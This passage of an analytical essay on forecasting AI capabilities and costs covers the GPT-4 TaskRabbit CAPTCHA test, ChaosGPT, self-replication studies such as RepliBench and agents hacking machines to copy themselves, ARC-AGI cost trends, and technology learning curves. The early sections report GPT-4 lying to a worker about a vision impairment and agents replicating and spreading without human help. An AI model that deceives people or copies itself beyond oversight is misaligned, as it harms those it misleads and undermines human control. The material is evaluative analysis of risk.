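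None of this makes the evidence in the first paper stronger. Later models don't refute Rohlf's critique either, because he was writing about the models of early 2024. But a reader who took the critique as a reason to expect slow progress would have been badly wrong. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was better evidence of the trend than the 87% figure, because both models had the same access to published exploits and only GPT-4 could use them.

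### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, was one of the first widely available AI agents. The user stated a goal, and the program had GPT-4 divide it into smaller tasks. GPT-4 then worked on them with web searches and files, and used the results to decide what to do next. Some observers suggested that the program might be able to improve its own code. In practice it often repeated the same task endlessly, made up information and ran up large bills. A reporter who asked it for a public figure's email address did not get an accurate answer.

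Auto-GPT did show a weak form of autonomy, because it planned and acted by itself, though badly. By 2026, agents that worked in a similar loop with much better models could complete programming tasks that take people many hours.

ChaosGPT was a version of Auto-GPT that a user had instructed to destroy humanity. It looked up information about nuclear weapons, posted hostile messages on Twitter, and attracted wide press coverage. It did none of the difficult parts of destroying humanity, so it was no evidence about how soon an AI system might be able to do so. It did show that somebody would give an agent such a goal within two weeks of Auto-GPT's release, which is relevant to whether people will misuse a capability once they have it.

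### The hired worker and the CAPTCHA

According to *Managing risks of our own work*, a post by ARC Evals (later METR), Richards said that Auto-GPT was inspired by a description of OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which ARC Evals had run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one test that became famous, in which GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said that it had a vision impairment. Many people took the story to show that an AI could overcome an obstacle on its own initiative by deceiving a person. The report also gives ARC Evals' conclusion that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

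The transcript, which ARC Evals published later in *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much of the work people did. The prompt gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a debit card with $250 and the instruction to hire a human. A researcher operated the web browser on the model's instructions. The worker set up an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service as asked, but logging in to it required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed to delegate this to a copy of itself, which could not have seen the puzzle either. The researcher deleted that idea and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. By the time GPT-4 went to submit the worker's final answer, the puzzle had expired, and the researcher stopped the test without GPT-4 having got into the account.

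ARC Evals had deliberately allowed this help to explore abilities slightly beyond the model's reach, and stopped doing so in later tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) acknowledges the "heavy human scaffolding" but still treats the incident as proof that GPT-4 was competent at social manipulation. The prompt had given GPT-4 a false identity, but nobody told it to invent a disability, and the excuse worked. However, deceiving one worker who was being paid to help is weak evidence of a general skill at deceiving people.

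*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents now solve conventional CAPTCHAs at high rates. It introduces 125 new ones that require reasoning about three-dimensional scenes, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1% of them, compared with 94.1% for people. The GPT-4 agent in the 2023 test could not process images, so its conversation with the worker gave no indication of when models would be able to solve CAPTCHAs without a worker's help.

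### The claim of self-replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that two AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) instructed agents based on two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the local device. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The agent based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 in 5 of 10. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a problem. Pan and colleagues warned that such systems could eventually form an uncontrolled population and take over more and more computers.

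The agents copied themselves without human help, which took planning and often some repair work. But each started in a folder that contained its own program and model, on a machine with enough computing power for two copies, and nobody was trying to stop it. The experiment showed that an agent could install and start a copy of itself when it had everything it needed. The warning about an uncontrolled population depends on the further assumption that an agent could get those things in the outside world.

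The result did expose a weakness in the developers' reassurances. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported no successes in 100 trials on tasks related to replication, and OpenAI and Google had published similarly reassuring results for other models. The Fudan group succeeded with models that ranked below the developers' best. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. They pointed out that the developers had tested separate parts of the process and had not published enough about their scaffolds for others to repeat the tests. Their definition of self-replication still assumed that the agent had access to the target device.

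The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests more of what an agent would need outside a laboratory. It covers four abilities: obtaining the model's parameters, getting money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running when people try to regain control. The best of seven leading models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of 9. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of tries can meet it. The models were good at renting computers but failed every identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would last.

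The two sets of results are compatible, because the Fudan agents did not have to do the tasks on which models did worst in *RepliBench*. The AI Security Institute says that a model that fails some parts of its test probably cannot replicate in the outside world, but that passing them all would not prove that it can, because nobody has tested it on the whole sequence. The Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these abilities had improved by the third quarter of 2025, though only in simplified environments.

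*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) added one of the missing steps by requiring agents to break into another machine before installing a copy there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The Claude models had no access to their own parameters, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Open-weight models copied themselves in up to 33% of runs, and some of those copies went on to break into further machines. But the experiment gave each target one easy flaw and no defences, and the agents did not have to pay for computing power, pass an identity check or keep a copy running while somebody tried to remove it.

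## How fast AI capabilities become cheaper after they first appear

A demonstration can show a real capability and still cost far more than most people would pay to use it. OpenAI's o3 preview is useful for studying how long the high cost lasts, because ARC Prize has kept testing newer models on the puzzle set the preview attempted, ARC-AGI-1, and recording each model's cost.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
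| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 (estimate) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Between the first row and the last, the cost of scoring at least 87% fell by a factor of roughly 200,000 in 19 months. The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder, an AI news site. The GPT-5.2 Pro result comes from ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, and the last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

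### What the o3 figures measure

The figure of $4,560 per puzzle is an estimate. OpenAI did not sell the preview, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a similar model, and it has changed its choice of model twice. At the time of the announcement, estimates for the larger run were between $3,000 and $4,000 a puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, one of OpenAI's most expensive models. Part of its table still seems to use that price, about $600 per million tokens, at which the larger run would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle and the smaller one about $200. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the $4,560 and $26 in the table. The highest estimate for the larger run is therefore about ten times the lowest.

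The December o3 result became cheaper only with a later model. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview tested in December, adapted for chat and limited to less inference compute. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize gave it no official score. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles but said that it had not trained the released model on them directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller.

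The starting price was also high because of how OpenAI chose to run the test. Six attempts at a puzzle cost $26, and this run solved about 76% of the puzzles. Raising the number of attempts to 1,024 cost another $4,534 a puzzle and added 12 percentage points. The cost fell by a factor of about 2,000 a year measured from the larger run and nearly 90 a year measured from the smaller one, even though the two-cent model scored 13 points higher than the smaller run. Much of the larger fall therefore came from dropping the extra attempts, which had added little accuracy for their cost.

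Most of the first year's saving came from using fewer tokens. The preview's larger run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. Willison gives GPT-5.2 Pro's price as $168 per million output tokens, so its $11.64 per puzzle pays for at most about 70,000. The number of tokens therefore fell by a factor of about 800, while the price per token doubled from the $80 per million that ARC Prize assumes for the preview.

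Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize introduced in 2025. Late that year the company Poetiq built a scaffold that made a model repeatedly revise its answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scaffold raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% at $0.81 a puzzle to 54% at $31. By December a version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. In July 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at four cents, so the cost per puzzle had fallen by a factor of almost 800 in at most ten months. In both cases the first system needed many attempts or revisions to get its score, and later models needed far fewer.

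### What the price studies find

Two sets of puzzles from one organisation can't establish a general rate, and people remember the o3 case partly because it was so extreme. Studies of many models give a better idea of what usually happens. They differ in which parts of the cost they measure:

cost per success = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Epoch AI tracked the price per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) multiplies that price by the number of tokens each model used to get the cost of running a whole test. It also quotes results from Erol and colleagues (2025), who measured the "cost of pass", the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the same as cost per success. A fourth set of figures comes from WeirdML, a collection of 19 unusual programming tasks in machine learning.

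| Study | What it measured | How many times cheaper each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Price per token of models that reach a given score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test, at a given score | 5 to 12 |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer in mathematics | 3 on one test, 25 on another |
| WeirdML | Cost per task, at a given score | About 64 (halving every two months) |

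Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of a given capability falls, using six benchmarks and about three years of prices. On each benchmark it chose milestones, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For each milestone, it fitted a line to the prices of the models that matched it more cheaply than any earlier model. For the GPT-4 milestone on GPQA Diamond, the line falls by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a fall by a factor of 27 per year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

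The figure of 900 comes from the steepest line in Epoch AI's data, which is fitted to just four models released over seven months. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of 63. The fitted line falls by a factor of about 53, which becomes about 900 when projected over a full year. Nothing in the data became 900 times cheaper within a year, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls might not last.

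Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. It fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, the estimate was 4.7, but it was based on only 13 data points and had a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32. The cost of software repairs at a given level might therefore have fallen very fast or even risen. This uncertainty is a serious problem for forecasting cyberattacks, because programming is the closest of the three subjects to hacking.

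### Why the estimates disagree

Newer models often think at length before they answer, so a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per question. Epoch AI's method doesn't account for this, and Gundlach and colleagues give it as one reason their estimates are lower. They also included many more models per benchmark.

They also suggest that prices fell unusually fast in the technology's first years, which their data don't cover. This explanation is less convincing because Epoch AI found that prices fell fastest in the most recent year of its data.

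The level of performance makes a larger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest level fell by a factor of 31 per year, and that of the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. Epoch AI also found very different rates for different milestones. A newly demonstrated capability is by definition near the top, so the faster rates are probably the better guide to its first year or two. The first model to reach a new level tends to be large and expensive to run, which leaves more room for savings. The cost of a capability should then fall more slowly as it ages.

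Some of the disagreement between estimates comes from the statistical method. On WeirdML, reasonable ways of fitting a line to the same prices give declines from 33-fold to about 150-fold a year. Erol and colleagues used one method throughout and still found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A single rate for "AI" therefore omits most of the uncertainty.

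### Hardware, competition and algorithms

A price can fall because chips improve, because sellers accept smaller profits or because models need less computation. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to such a model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run. If prices fall faster among all models than among open-weight ones, the difference should come from shrinking profits on the other models. They then remove the effect of hardware, using an estimate that the same computing performance costs 30% less each year, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The three factors multiply to give the total fall in price.

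| Yearly factor | Science questions | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Competition accounts for almost all of the difference between the two subjects. Without it, both totals in the table would be between 4 and 5. This matters for forecasts because competition can lower a price only until the profit is gone. In an earlier analysis of prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argued that where prices had fallen by a factor of 100 to 1,000 a year, competition probably explained much of the fall, and that those falls were already slowing.

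The split is rough, however. For open-weight models in mathematics, the confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 11.3 times a year, which is wide enough that competition might have contributed nothing. The method also assumes that profits on open-weight models stayed the same.

"Algorithms" is a broad label for whatever the other two factors do not explain. It includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model runs for each token. It also includes better training data and more efficient ways of serving many users at once. Some of these make every use of a model cheaper, but distillation makes a particular ability cheaper only if someone trains a small model that has it.

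### Calculating the waiting time

If a task costs *C* today and becomes *f* times cheaper each year, it will cost *C*/*f*^*t* after *t* years. Setting this equal to a target cost *T* and solving for *t* gives the waiting time:

years = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*f*)

ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, which makes a natural target price for o3. The true cost of human labour was higher. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that participants in tests of ARC-AGI-2 also received $115 to $150 for turning up. The last row of the next table is an invented example, which pairs a demonstration that only a government or large company could afford with a price that most individuals could afford.

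| Fall in cost | 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 40 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4,500 to $5 | 4.2 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| $26 to $5 | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| $1 million to $1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |

The actual wait was shorter than any figure in the first row. After one year, GPT-5.2 Pro, at a cost of $11.64, did slightly better than the preview's larger run. The cost dropped below $5 within 19 months as it fell to two cents. A forecaster who applied the usual 5- to 10-fold annual cost decline to the $4,500 figure would have expected to wait until 2028 or 2029.

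Starting from the $26 run would have worked better. It gives a forecast that the cost of scoring about 76% would fall to $5 in the second half of 2025. The results from that period fall on either side of this forecast but don't quite test it, because GPT-5 cost far less than $5 but scored only 66%, while GPT-5.2 Pro cost more than $5 but scored 90.5%. So before applying a yearly rate, a forecaster should ask how much of the demonstration's cost was necessary. A cheaper reported run that did nearly as well is usually the better starting point.

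The exception is when the forecaster cares specifically about the tasks that only the expensive run could do. In the o3 preview, these were about 12 of every 100 puzzles, and each cost more than $38,000 in additional computation. At least some of these soon became cheaper to solve. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89 of the 100 puzzles, which must include some that the smaller run had failed.

An error in the starting cost has a limited effect on the wait, because the formula uses the cost's logarithm. If costs fall tenfold each year, the tenfold range of estimates for the o3 run changes the wait by one year. Errors in the rate matter more. Gundlach and colleagues report a confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5 times a year for the science questions, which would put the wait between 2.8 and 7.6 years, compared with 4.2 in the table. At the 1.7 times a year they found for the lowest level of performance,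 the wait would be nearly 13 years.

These results partly support the LessWrong commenter who expected costs to fall within months because OpenAI had shown an unoptimised version of o3. Costs on ARC-AGI fell much faster than the general trend, largely because that version was unoptimised, but the fall took closer to a year. The commenter was writing about FrontierMath, however, and the ARC-AGI figures do not show how quickly the cost of solving FrontierMath problems fell.

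### Whether dangerous capabilities would follow the same trend

One objection is that all of these figures come from tests that AI companies were trying to do well on. Chollet and colleagues, who run the ARC-AGI test, say that four leading developers reported scores on it when they released models in 2025, and think that models have absorbed knowledge of this kind of puzzle in training. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to the test. The puzzles behind the scores above are only "semi-private", because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its models.

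Leaked puzzles cannot be the whole explanation. ARC Prize also holds a competition on a fully private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which programs must run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the budget for these entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The winning score in 2025 was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, with the best reaching 91.25%. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had written that closing the efficiency gap would take fundamental science and new ideas, so the people who knew the test best may have underestimated how close a cheap solution was. But the teams had built their programs for this one type of puzzle, which is what the objection is about.

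ARC-AGI-3 supports the objection better. This test, launched in March 2026, puts the model in small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that the successor to DeepSeek's two-cent model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had already scored 62.7% on the new test in September, in a run that cost $26,000. The cheap model had nearly caught up with the best models on the old puzzles but was still far behind on the new ones. Cheap models may also catch up on ARC-AGI-3, as they did on ARC-AGI-2, where even the released o3 had scored below 3% in April 2025. Until they do, the falling price of a benchmark score exaggerates how cheap the underlying general ability has become.

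A dangerous capability should therefore become cheaper fastest if it depends on skills that companies are already trying to sell. Hacking, for example, depends heavily on programming. Capabilities that have no commercial use, or that developers train their models not to show, may become cheaper more slowly.

A lack of commercial demand may also explain why AlphaZero, the LessWrong sceptic's example, had not become a thousand times cheaper even after years. Nobody sells AlphaZero's games, so there is no price to track and little financial reward for making them cheaper to produce. The example suggests that costs do not fall automatically, but it is a poor guide to how costs change for products that many companies compete to supply.

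Prices can also differ from the cost of running a model. A company may sell access at a loss to win customers, or charge several times what the model costs to run. In April 2025 the released o3 cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at its medium setting. A later table in ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists $0.83 at the high setting, which normally uses more tokens, so OpenAI had evidently cut its price. For someone planning an attack, the price matters rather than the company's cost, provided the price lasts. A company can end a subsidy or block a customer, but DeepSeek has published the weights of V4 Flash, so anyone with the hardware can keep running it at cost.

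In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that AI was very unlikely to transform the economy by 2043. They treated low running costs as a separate requirement from inventing the necessary algorithms. They were right to separate the two, since a system can be capable and still too expensive to use. But the price studies suggest that running costs are often a much smaller obstacle than invention. For most of the scores these studies tracked, the cost of matching an existing result fell at least severalfold each year.

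This fall in cost holds only while the task stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even as each fixed level of performance became cheaper. For example, if tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, the best available performance costs 10 times more. On the science questions, about half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

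The waiting-time formula therefore suits a fixed target, such as an old program that nobody updates. An attacker facing defenders who keep improving may always need a model close to the best available, and the price of such models has been rising.

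## What other technologies show about first demonstrations and later costs

Price records for AI models cover only a few years, but those for other technologies go back decades. Two simple rules describe many of these longer records surprisingly well.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by roughly the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this to other products:

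cost of a unit = *a* × *X*^*b*

Here *X* is the total number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first one, and *b* is a negative number. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost per unit by 2^*b*, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^*b*, called the learning rate.

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In studies of technology costs, the name means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, as the waiting-time formula for AI prices assumed:

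cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(*μt*)

If the technology is getting cheaper, *μ* is negative.

Solar panels illustrate both rules. According to a chart in Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, panels cost $106.09 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 per watt in 2019, when it had installed 578,553 megawatts. Between those years, capacity doubled about 20.9 times and the price fell by a factor of 279. The price therefore fell by an average of 24% with each doubling (279^(−1/20.9) ≈ 0.76), which is the learning rate. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives a slightly lower rate, probably because it doesn't rely on the two end points alone. Over the 43 years, the price fell by an average of 12% a year.

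The two rules give similar predictions here because capacity grew steadily, doubling about every two years. For a proof of concept, though, Moore's law implies that the cost will fall with time, while Wright's law implies that it will stay the same unless somebody makes more units. Under Wright's law, the cost can fall quickly at first because a new technology needs little extra production to double its total. The first doubling after 1976 took only another 0.3 megawatts of solar panels, while the first after 2019 took another 578,553 megawatts.

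Past data can't easily show which rule is right. Production of most technologies has grown at a fairly constant rate, which makes the two rules almost indistinguishable, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They also point out that falling costs may cause production to grow, rather than the reverse, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. They cite research in which technologies improved a great deal before production had grown much.

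### How well the rules forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, then compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

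Errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The typical error they expected was a factor of two after 11 years, giving a range of 3 to 12 cents for 2020, and more than a factor of five after 21 years, giving a range of 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030.

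Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why. They treated each year's change in the logarithm of cost as an average trend plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The *τ* on its own is there because shocks accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* is there because a short record gives a poor estimate of the trend, and that mistake compounds every year. With five years of data, the bracket equals 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast, so the typical error is five times as large. With 33 years of data, the ten-year figure drops from 30 to 13.

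A fuller version of the model, in which a good year tends to follow a good year, matched the errors in more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Over periods longer than 11 years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted. The model has also held up since. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and falling about 10% a year, solar panels should have cost around $0.30 in 2023. They actually cost about $0.26, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*

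Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improve fastest improve most erratically. Across their data, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. In the AI price studies, the cost of a given score on science questions fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. If the same relationship held at that rate, then when the forecast for the next year was a 5.3-fold fall, the actual fall would typically be between 1.5-fold and 19-fold. This is only a rough guide, because no technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved nearly that fast.

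The median technology in the set became about 7% cheaper each year. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes 33 years. Only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing did much better, becoming 30% to 57% cheaper each year. The next fastest, polyester fibre, became 11% cheaper each year. AI's own record is therefore a better basis for forecasting how fast its costs will fall. Other technologies are more useful for judging whether a crude demonstration leads to falling costs at all.

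### Solar cells and DNA sequencing

| Technology | Date | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels, per watt | 1956 | $256 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) |
| | 1976 | $106 (2019 dollars) |
| | 2013 | $0.82 |
| | 2023 | $0.26 (2020 dollars) |
| Sequencing one human genome | September 2001 | $95 million |
| | 2022 | about $500 |

The solar figures come from Farmer and Lafond, Our World in Data, and Baumgärtner and Farmer. The sequencing figures are from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

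The first practical use of solar cells was to power a satellite, Vanguard I, in 1958. Few customers on the ground would have paid what the cells cost, but a satellite can't draw power from the grid. Adjusted for inflation, the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 over the 57 years from 1956 to 2013.

DNA sequencing became about 190,000 times cheaper in 21 years, while the cost of matching o3's best score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by about the same factor in 19 months. Sequencing costs fell unevenly. In January 2008, NHGRI's figures switched to a new generation of machines, which DataHub says brought a decade of cost reduction in a single year. A forecast extrapolated from the old machines would have missed that drop. *The real cost of sequencing* explains long exponential trends in computing as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then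 levels off as another takes over. The cost of a first demonstration may therefore be a poor guide to later costs if a different method replaces the one it used.

The task also became easier. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures since 2008 apply to laboratories that can compare their data with an existing human genome. The first project had to assemble a genome without one to compare against. The figures also leave out most of the data analysis. The saving is real, but $500 wouldn't cover everything a scientist would need to repeat the original achievement.

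### Nuclear power

French nuclear reactors became more expensive to build over time, even though conditions favored falling costs. Starting in the early 1970s, France built 58 reactors of the same basic kind for one national utility under stable regulations. Grubler (2009) found in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between the first generation and the last. The average construction time doubled, from 63 months to 126. The utility had moved to larger reactors because it expected them to cost less per kilowatt, but more complex building sites and new designs added more to the cost than the larger size saved. Grubler (2010) called this "negative learning" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*.

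Grubler had estimated the costs from the utility's investment reports. In 2012 the French audit office published official figures, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) used them to show a rise of 3.76% a year, compared with 8.97% using Grubler's estimates. It also found that costs fell as the utility repeated the same type of reactor, although each new type cost more than the last. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler's *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016) objected that the audit office had left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Both sides found that French costs rose overall, but they disagree about how steeply.

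American nuclear costs rose faster. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied 107 plants and calculated a learning rate of −115%, so costs more than doubled with every doubling of capacity. The mix of designs didn't explain the increase. Costs rose for all four standard designs that American companies had built often enough for industry guidelines to predict savings, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. In one common design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision.

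Other countries did better. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covered 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Its best example was South Korea, where costs fell. Koomey and colleagues replied that the Korean figures came from the country's own utility without an independent audit, and that all the figures omitted interest, which matters when construction takes many years. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have since stayed roughly level, although these figures also omit interest. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to domestic suppliers, along with stable regulation and cheap state finance.

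The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* points out that American reactor costs also fell for more than a decade before they began to rise in the 1970s. Koomey and colleagues think those early reactors were too small and too different from later ones to be relevant. But they are relevant to forecasting, because someone who extrapolated the falling costs of the demonstration reactors would have badly underestimated the cost of full-sized ones.

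### Supersonic flight and fusion

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, first flew in 1969 and carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, which showed that the technology worked. But the manufacturers built only 20 aircraft, and 14 of those entered airline service.

Going from one Concorde to 20 took 4.3 doublings, so even if each doubling had cut the cost by 20%, as with solar panels, the last aircraft would still have cost 38% as much as the first. More production would also have done little about Concorde's main problems. It burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and its sonic boom led the United States and other countries to ban supersonic airliners over land. Both problems came largely from the physics of flying faster than sound.

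Fusion power hasn't yet reached the stage at which production could make it cheaper. The first hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, showed that people could release fusion energy on a large scale. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that they would be able to control it within two decades. In December 2022, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, became the first to release more fusion energy (3.15 megajoules) than the lasers delivered to the target (2.05). The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The result was a proof of concept for ignition, but a power station would need roughly a hundred times as much energy from each shot to replace the electricity that this one used.

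Engineers already use Wright's law to project what fusion plants will cost. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to parts that factories might make repeatedly, such as magnet modules. But users have to assume a learning rate because there is no fleet of commercial fusion plants to measure one from.

### What separates the two groups

Koomey and colleagues explain much of the contrast between solar and nuclear power by how they are made. Factories make solar panels in huge numbers, so manufacturers can apply what they learn from one batch to the next, while a reactor is a construction project that takes years on a site with its own problems. They argue that in energy, making more units has saved far more money than making each unit bigger.

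Running an AI model is more like making solar panels, because every use repeats the same kind of computation, and a developer can test an improvement quickly and apply it to all later uses. Training the largest models is more like building reactors, because developers do it rarely and at great expense. A capability should therefore become cheap sooner if small models can learn it than if only the largest can. Unit size is an imperfect guide, however, since South Korea and China seem to have controlled costs while building very large reactors.

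Demand also differed. Solar cells had buyers at every price, beginning with satellite makers, whereas Concorde never found enough customers to pay for a second generation. AI models have a mass market, but that market helps make a dangerous capability cheaper only if the capability draws on skills customers already pay for, as hacking does.

The evidence is mixed on how much regulation is to blame for the cost of nuclear power. The cost of American containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules explained only part of the rise. Costs also rose in France, where the rules were stable, and fell in China, where the industry was heavily regulated. Frequent changes to the rules may raise costs more than strict rules do. AI developers have so far had much more freedom than reactor builders, and have been able to release new models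 every few months. Governments could restrict that freedom, but new rules for developers would not make it more expensive to run an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Concorde also faced a physical limit in a way that solar panels did not. AI models probably have a lot of room to become more efficient, at least on tasks that people can do, because the human brain does them on about 20 watts. But the brain shows only that much greater efficiency is possible, not that it is easy to achieve, just as fusion in the sun hasn't made it easy to build a reactor.

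These comparisons can't show how much each factor matters, because there are only five cases, all famous, and the factors tend to occur together. Small units, for example, are also easier to sell in large numbers.

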